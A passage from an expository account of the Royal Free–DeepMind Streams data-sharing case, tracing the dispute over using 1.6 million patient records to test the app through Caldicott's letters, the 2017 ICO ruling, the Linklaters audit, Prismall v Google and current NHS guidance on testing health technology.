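A Royal Free spokesperson defended the testing, saying the trust had taken "a safety-first approach", using real data to check that the app presented patient information accurately. The spokesperson said NHS organisations routinely did the same with new systems, and no responsible hospital would deploy one without thorough tests. Caldicott had already agreed that testing was necessary, but the trust did not say why testing should count as direct care, or why patients would have expected it to share their records in this way. The trust did say that it took her conclusions seriously, and Powis told Sky that he would welcome further guidance.

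HuffPost UK's *Google-Owned Tech Firm May Have 'Inappropriate Access' To 1.6m NHS Patient Files* printed DeepMind's statement at length. The statement took the same position and added that clinicians had tested Streams "with the full set of data" before using it on patients. There is an engineering reason to do this, since some faults appear only when a system processes the volume and variety of records it will handle in use. But the tests therefore involved the records of people who might never need the app. The company repeated that nobody had combined the data with Google products or used it for commercial purposes, though Caldicott had not suggested that anyone had.

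DeepMind also admitted on its website that it should have publicised its plans before starting work with the trust, and should have told patients how it would process their data. Dominic King, its clinical lead, said much the same to the technology site Ars Technica. This helped Caldicott's case, because DeepMind could hardly maintain that patients had expected the arrangement if it accepted that they had not heard about it.

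The clearest dissent came from Mark Wardle, a neurologist who had founded a company working on electronic patient records. He wrote on his blog that night that he was surprised Caldicott thought it might be inappropriate to test software for direct care on real patient information. He argued that hospitals could not introduce such software safely without these tests in the final stages of development. This was slightly unfair to Caldicott, who objected to the legal basis rather than the tests. His complaint is stronger on practical grounds, because a doctor who is told that testing is essential, but that the usual justification for sharing data does not cover it, can reasonably ask which justification would.

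Nicola Perrin led Understanding Patient Data, a group based at the Wellcome Trust that works on how organisations explain and govern the use of health information. She told Digital Health that testing was essential and that Caldicott had raised "an important question about the legal basis" for it. She wanted clearer regulation and more openness with patients.

medConfidential went much further than Caldicott. Its press release said that DeepMind had copied the records unlawfully and had to delete them, and its coordinator, Phil Booth, accused the company of breaking the law and lying about it. Caldicott had rejected the one legal basis that the trust put forward. She had not ruled on whether another might exist, and she had not told anyone to delete anything.

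The group's letter to her of 10 June was even angrier, but it made some specific charges. It said that DeepMind was privately telling journalists that it had an "alternate legal basis" for the processing. Only medConfidential reported this, and such a claim would have contradicted what the trust told Caldicott in February. The letter also said that DeepMind's press office had denied seeing Caldicott's letter while reporters were looking at a page that proved otherwise. Outsiders could more easily check the third charge. The published version of the November 2016 processing agreement lacked page 12, which listed the data that DeepMind would receive. DeepMind had said it wanted to be among the most transparent companies in NHS IT, but according to medConfidential, it had promised to restore the page and had not done so. The group wrote that it had seen no evidence of intentional malfeasance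 and believed that DeepMind was hiding its embarrassment.

medConfidential's letter also contained an answer to Wardle, though it did not mention him. The group argued that developers should build a prototype with synthetic data, have clinicians test it away from patients, move towards real records with the proper approvals, and only then bring it into a care setting. It compared DeepMind's approach to a drug company making a new compound and trying it directly on patients. The comparison is exaggerated, because by Powis's account the patients' treatment never depended on the app during the tests, so the risk was to their privacy, not their health. The proposed sequence is still sensible, and the group had no major concerns about DeepMind's projects at three other London hospital trusts. But the sequence also ends up using real records, and medConfidential did not specify which approvals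 a hospital would need by then.

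## The July 2017 ruling and the later dispute over testing

The ICO announced its ruling on 3 July 2017. In a letter to the trust, Elizabeth Denham concluded that DeepMind's processing of about 1.6 million patients' records to test Streams "did not fully comply" with the Data Protection Act 1998. She found breaches of four of the Act's eight principles. She agreed with Caldicott about the legal basis and patients' expectations. She also criticised the number of records, the lack of information for patients and the contract, none of which Caldicott's case in February had depended on.

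### The four breaches

Under the first principle, on fair and lawful processing, Denham did not accept that the testing was direct care, so the trust could not rely on implied consent. Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017) quotes her as writing that the trust had no "valid basis" for the processing under the duty of confidence and had therefore breached that duty. Caldicott had told the trust only that its chosen basis was inappropriate. Like Caldicott, Denham could not make a binding ruling on the common law, but she had to take a view on it to apply the Act.

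She also applied Caldicott's test of reasonable expectations. The National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection* (2017) gives her example of a patient who had gone to accident and emergency at the Royal Free in the previous five years. That patient would not have expected a third party to have access to their data to test a new mobile app.

The processing was also unfair, because the trust had not told patients enough about it. The same failure breached the sixth principle, which protected people's rights over their data, because patients who did not know about the testing could not object to it.

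Under the third principle, personal data must not be excessive for its purpose, and Denham found that the trust had not shown why the test needed 1.6 million records. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) that the Act did not specify whether to judge excess by the whole dataset or by what an organisation holds on each person, and that Denham had judged it by the whole dataset. This hurt the trust because Powis had defended the transfer patient by patient, arguing that anyone might return and need their history. That argument does little to explain why a test needs everyone's records at once.

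The seventh principle covered security and organisational controls, including contracts with data processors. Denham thought the September 2015 agreement did too little to ensure that DeepMind used only the minimum data, and only for limited purposes. She was also concerned that the trust had not completed a privacy impact assessment before the project began.

Caldicott had already raised the contract, the assessment and the lack of information for patients with Denham in October 2016.

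### An undertaking and no fine

Denham accepted that DeepMind was a data processor acting for the trust, which made the trust answerable for all four breaches. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, a commentary by another law firm, calls DeepMind's involvement "in many ways, a red herring", because most of the criticisms would have applied if the hospital had built and tested the app alone. That argument is right about direct care, since testing an app is not treatment even when a hospital's own staff do it. It is less convincing about patients' expectations, because Denham's example depended on a third party having access to the data, and patients would probably be less surprised to learn that the hospital's own IT department had used their records.

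The ICO did not fine the trust. Mishcon de Reya had expected a fine near the £500,000 maximum, given the sensitivity and volume of the data. A&O Shearman doubted that the ICO could have imposed any fine, because it would have had to show a breach of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress. In the 2012 Brighton case, hard drives holding patient records had ended up for sale on eBay, but nobody had found the Royal Free's records outside DeepMind's secure systems.

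The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise that does not depend on any statutory power. According to the ICO's press release, *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit. Doctors could keep using Streams in the meantime, and DeepMind did not have to delete the records, although medConfidential had demanded that it do so.

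The trust accepted the findings. It assured patients that it had never used their information "for anything other than delivering patient care or ensuring their safety". A year earlier Powis had told Caldicott that DeepMind used the data only for direct care. The new wording listed safety separately from care, which was closer to her view of the tests.

Caldicott published her own comment the same day. In the National Data Guardian's *Communication, expectations, innovation*, she said that implied consent "cannot be used to develop or test new technology", even when the intended result is care. By naming both development and testing, she removed the ambiguity that Powis had found in her December letter. She added that a laudable aim "is not enough legally" to allow sharing identifiable data without asking people first. Read literally, this overstates the law, because section 251 permits some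 sharing without asking.

DeepMind's response was more apologetic than the trust's. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, admitted that the company had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. They wrote "We got that wrong" about treating Streams as technology for clinicians rather than something patients and the public should help shape. They reported the finding on the legal basis without saying whether they agreed with it.

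### The question about live use

The ruling concerned the testing period. By the time Denham announced it, doctors had been using Streams for several months, and her office had to decide whether implied consent covered that use.

On 20 October 2017 Victoria Cetinkaya, a policy officer at the ICO, raised the problem with Caldicott's office in an email that the National Data Guardian later released. She had read Alan Hassey's article, where he wrote that implied consent covers sharing that informs decisions about "an individual's health and care". But Streams held more than a million records, and it would inform care decisions only for the minority of patients who came back to the hospital and had a blood test. She asked whether the reference to an individual made implied consent unsuitable, or whether it could apply "on a more general level".

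This was close to the grey area that Julian Huppert had raised in July 2016. Caldicott's test of the purpose at the time does not settle it. After launch the system's purpose was care, but it held most people's records only as a precaution. Caldicott's office gave the ICO informal guidance by telephone on 30 October, but the released emails do not record what the guidance was.

In a February 2019 email, Cetinkaya referred to a recent meeting at which the two offices had discussed proportionality as an issue at the "direct care" stage of use. By then the offices seem to have accepted that live use could be direct care, provided the hospital held no more data than it could justify.

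Cetinkaya also asked about risk stratification for case finding, where an organisation searches a local population's records for people at high risk so that their own doctors can offer them care. Jenny Westaway, from Caldicott's office, replied that organisations doing this should assess whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, including whether they could practicably exclude patients who were unlikely to be selected. In a similar assessment for Streams, the trust would consider whether it could leave out the patient with the old broken arm. The comparison is also unfavourable to the trust in another way, because Westaway understood that risk stratification had section 251 support and used the NHS number as the only identifier, whereas the Royal Free relied on implied consent and held names and addresses.

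### The Linklaters audit

The trust commissioned the law firm Linklaters to do the audit and published its report in June 2018. Royal Free London said the report found that the trust's use of Streams was lawful and that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, but recommended some improvements. According to DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, Linklaters advised the trust to end the January 2016 memorandum of understanding, which had set out much wider plans for the two organisations. Linklaters also recommended that the contract require DeepMind to warn the trust if an instruction appeared to break data protection law.

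DeepMind described the exercise as an audit of current arrangements, but Linklaters also defended the earlier testing. The firm concluded that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, although Denham had found that it had and the trust had accepted her findings.

According to Caldicott's later letter, Linklaters considered the testing part of providing care because its "sole purpose" was eventually to use Streams to care for "those patients". That description does not fit the many people who would never return, and Caldicott had already rejected the argument that testing counted as direct care because the app would eventually be used for it.

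Linklaters' more ambitious argument did not depend on the definition of direct care. The firm proposed that a disclosure does not breach confidence if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. It took this test largely from *Source Informatics*, a case about a company that wanted to buy anonymised prescription data from pharmacists. The Court of Appeal had asked whether the scheme would trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience, and decided that it would not.

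If the same test applied to Streams, the trust would have had a good chance of passing it. The neurologist Mark Wardle, for example, thought it would be wrong not to test the software on real records. But doctors and patients can see the same disclosure differently. Hassey shared data on his diabetic patients and saw nothing wrong with it, but one of them was appalled.

Linklaters also called DeepMind a "confidential agent" of the trust, and argued that a breach of confidence requires some detriment to the person concerned.

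### Caldicott's reply of August 2018

In *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free London NHS Hospital* (9 August 2018), Denham asked for Caldicott's views on the audit. More than a year after the ruling, hospitals still had no official account of what the trust should have done. Denham needed to understand how hospitals could introduce technologies like Streams without breaching confidentiality, and she knew of no guidance that specifically addressed this.

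Caldicott answered on 21 August with a letter explaining her "fundamental disagreement" with the conscience test. The National Data Guardian published the letter the following year.

Caldicott's legal objection was that *Source Informatics* concerned anonymised information and came before the Human Rights Act 1998 took effect. She cited Lord Woolf's remark in a 2002 case, *A v B plc*, that the older authorities on breach of confidence were "largely of historic interest only". She also cited *Campbell v MGN*, in which the model Naomi Campbell sued a newspaper publisher over reports of her treatment for addiction. Lord Hope assessed the disclosure in that case by imagining himself as a reasonable person who needed that treatment. In her view, the courts had moved firmly towards the patient's reasonable expectations.

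These cases are good authority for preferring the patient's viewpoint to the doctor's, but weaker authority on Streams, because both concerned the press and neither involved a hospital giving records to a contractor under strict controls. A court could accept Caldicott's test and still decide that patients would expect some testing of the app.

Her other reasons for putting the patient first were mostly matters of policy. Professional guidance already told doctors to consider what patients would expect, data protection law was giving people stronger rights, and medicine was becoming less paternalistic. She also feared that a test based on clinicians' consciences would damage public confidence. These are good reasons for a regulator or a health department to adopt her approach, but they do not oblige a judge to.

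Caldicott agreed with Linklaters that few judgments addressed the limits of implied consent. She relied mainly on the health service's custom and practice, as set out in her 2013 review and by the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator. Linklaters had quoted her panel's observation that implied consent was "coming under strain", and Caldicott replied that the strain came from people misusing it. She repeated her February 2017 conclusion on testing and added that hospitals should consider the testing of a system separately from its operation.

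Her point about proportionality also applied to the live system. She questioned the use of so many people's records, containing such a breadth of information, for "the testing and operation" of a system that would benefit relatively few of them, and suggested the comparison with risk stratification in this context. She welcomed the evidence that Streams was helping patients, but she had not approved the size of the live database.

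She argued that a patient need not show any detriment beyond the interference with their reasonable expectation of privacy, and cited four cases in support, including *Source Informatics*, on which Linklaters had based its conscience test. She discussed the "confidential agent" more briefly and doubted that the field needed another concept.

Finally, she recommended that new guidance include the principle that the more unexpected or controversial a use of data is, the more an organisation should do to bring it within patients' expectations. A hospital could, for example, publicise a test in advance. The principle would leave open how much publicity was enough, and whether publicity could ever allow a hospital to rely on implied consent for testing.

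### The case closes

In July 2019 the ICO confirmed that the trust had completed everything the undertaking required. According to the trust's later note on its audit announcement, the ICO had "no further outstanding concerns regarding the current processing" in Streams. This applied only to current processing, and the ICO did not withdraw its finding about 2015 and 2016 or adopt Linklaters' defence of the tests.

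Caldicott's office released her exchange with Denham after a freedom of information request on 1 August. On 23 August, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott called the purpose of the transfer "very well-intentioned" and repeated that its legal basis had not been appropriate. She hoped other hospitals would treat the affair as a cautionary tale. She was also helping the Health Research Authority clarify its guidance on using patient data to develop technology.

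The trust stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury in about November 2019 and had abandoned the app altogether by the end of January 2023.

### Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, took the dispute to court by suing Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He dropped his first claim, made under data protection law, after the Supreme Court blocked a similar mass action against Google. In April 2022 he began another, for misuse of private information. Such a claim succeeds only if the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court then weighs against any competing interest. Both sides agreed that patients give implied consent to direct care, so the court had to consider which uses of the records counted as care.

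Google's main witness was Cían Hughes, a doctor who had helped to develop Streams. His account, in the High Court's *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (2023), is much more detailed than anything the trust had said publicly. DeepMind designed and built the app with invented data. It then loaded all the transferred records into Streams, but during the clinical tests staff looked only at the records of patients under the renal team, an estimated 200 to 300 people. Clinicians compared what the app showed with what they found through their usual practice.

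Hughes said these tests had nothing to do with refining the app's design or functionality. That is hard to reconcile with Caldicott's October 2016 letter to the ICO, in which she wrote that the trust had described testing focused on such refinements (National Data Guardian, 2016).

He also explained why the trust had transferred the records so early. It was already sending a data feed to University College London for a previous kidney project, and found it more efficient to redirect the feed to DeepMind than to close it and start again. It sent the historical records at about the same time. Everyone had expected Streams to be ready sooner than it was.

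On 19 May 2023, Mrs Justice Heather Williams held that using the renal patients' records in these tests was "clearly an aspect of direct care". She considered Caldicott's letter of August 2018, but thought it relied on a "blanket proposition" that no use of records before the launch could be direct care, and that the position was "more nuanced".

Her view of the transfer was more favourable to Caldicott. She reasoned that loading records into the app when it needed them would be direct care, because the app could not work without them. But the trust had sent the records some 16 months before the launch, possibly for wider purposes. Prismall had a realistic prospect of showing that this early transfer, and the storage of records for up to 12 months, fell outside direct care.

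The judge and Caldicott were partly answering different questions. Caldicott asked why the trust had transferred 1.6 million records, while the judge separated that transfer from clinicians' later use of a few hundred of them. Caldicott's rule would also apply to a hospital that loads real records into a new system the night before launch. The judge's approach handles that case better, without undermining most of her objection to the Streams transfer.

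The ruling on testing has limited weight as a precedent. The judge made it without a trial, on evidence from Google's side that Prismall could not contradict in detail, and the claim was for misuse of private information, not breach of confidence. The case failed for a different reason. In this kind of group action every member must have a viable claim, so the judge had to consider the weakest possible claim, that of someone who had visited the hospital once, perhaps left without seeing a clinician, and had already made the visit public. That person had no realistic claim, so the whole action failed.

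The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in December 2024. In *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), three judges agreed that the members of the group did not share "the same interest". They declined to define the limits of direct care and left open how many people's data the tests had used. They also did not rule out claims by individual patients, which both sides accepted might succeed if brought in time. The High Court's view of testing therefore still stands, but the Court of Appeal has not endorsed it.

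### The rule on testing today

As of June 2026, guidance from the Health Research Authority still follows Caldicott. The Authority treats the live use of a healthcare technology as direct care, for which the care team can rely on implied consent, but it excludes developing the technology and testing it, whether before or after deployment. The guidance makes no exception for AI or for simpler software like Streams.

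The Authority last reviewed this guidance in January 2023, four months before the High Court called one form of testing direct care. A hospital that wanted to run a similar side-by-side comparison could now cite the judge, but it would be acting against guidance that the NHS labels as legally required. Few hospitals are likely to take that risk when other routes exist.

The Health Research Authority accepts that synthetic or anonymous data may not be good enough to check a product's safety in a clinical setting. Its guidance for developers states that a company outside the direct care team needs a lawful basis in both confidentiality law and data protection law before it receives identifiable records. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Step 5 getting research approvals if needed* states that testing, training or validating a product in a live health setting may count as research. If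 it does, the developer would need the Authority's approval, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group would advise on any use of confidential records.

The Health Research Authority's *Identification by those directly involved in providing, supporting or advising on care* considers a third party that uses an algorithm to search all of a trust's records for people to invite into research. It concludes that patients would not expect this, and that relying on implied consent would put public trust at significant risk. The purpose in that case is recruitment rather than testing, but Caldicott made the same objection about Streams, that everyone's records were being used for the sake of a few.

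The guidance is stricter than Caldicott's letters in one respect. The letters dealt with testing before a system went live, while the guidance also excludes tests after deployment from direct care. According to Hughes, DeepMind staff checked each update to Streams by comparing the old and new versions on the records of 10 to 15 patients. Under the current wording, even that check would need a basis other than implied consent. The Health Research Authority's *Deploying your adopted digital technology*, the version for hospitals that buy technology, is less clear. It counts adopting a product used directly in treatment as direct care, but excludes "testing or adoption" in the next sentence.
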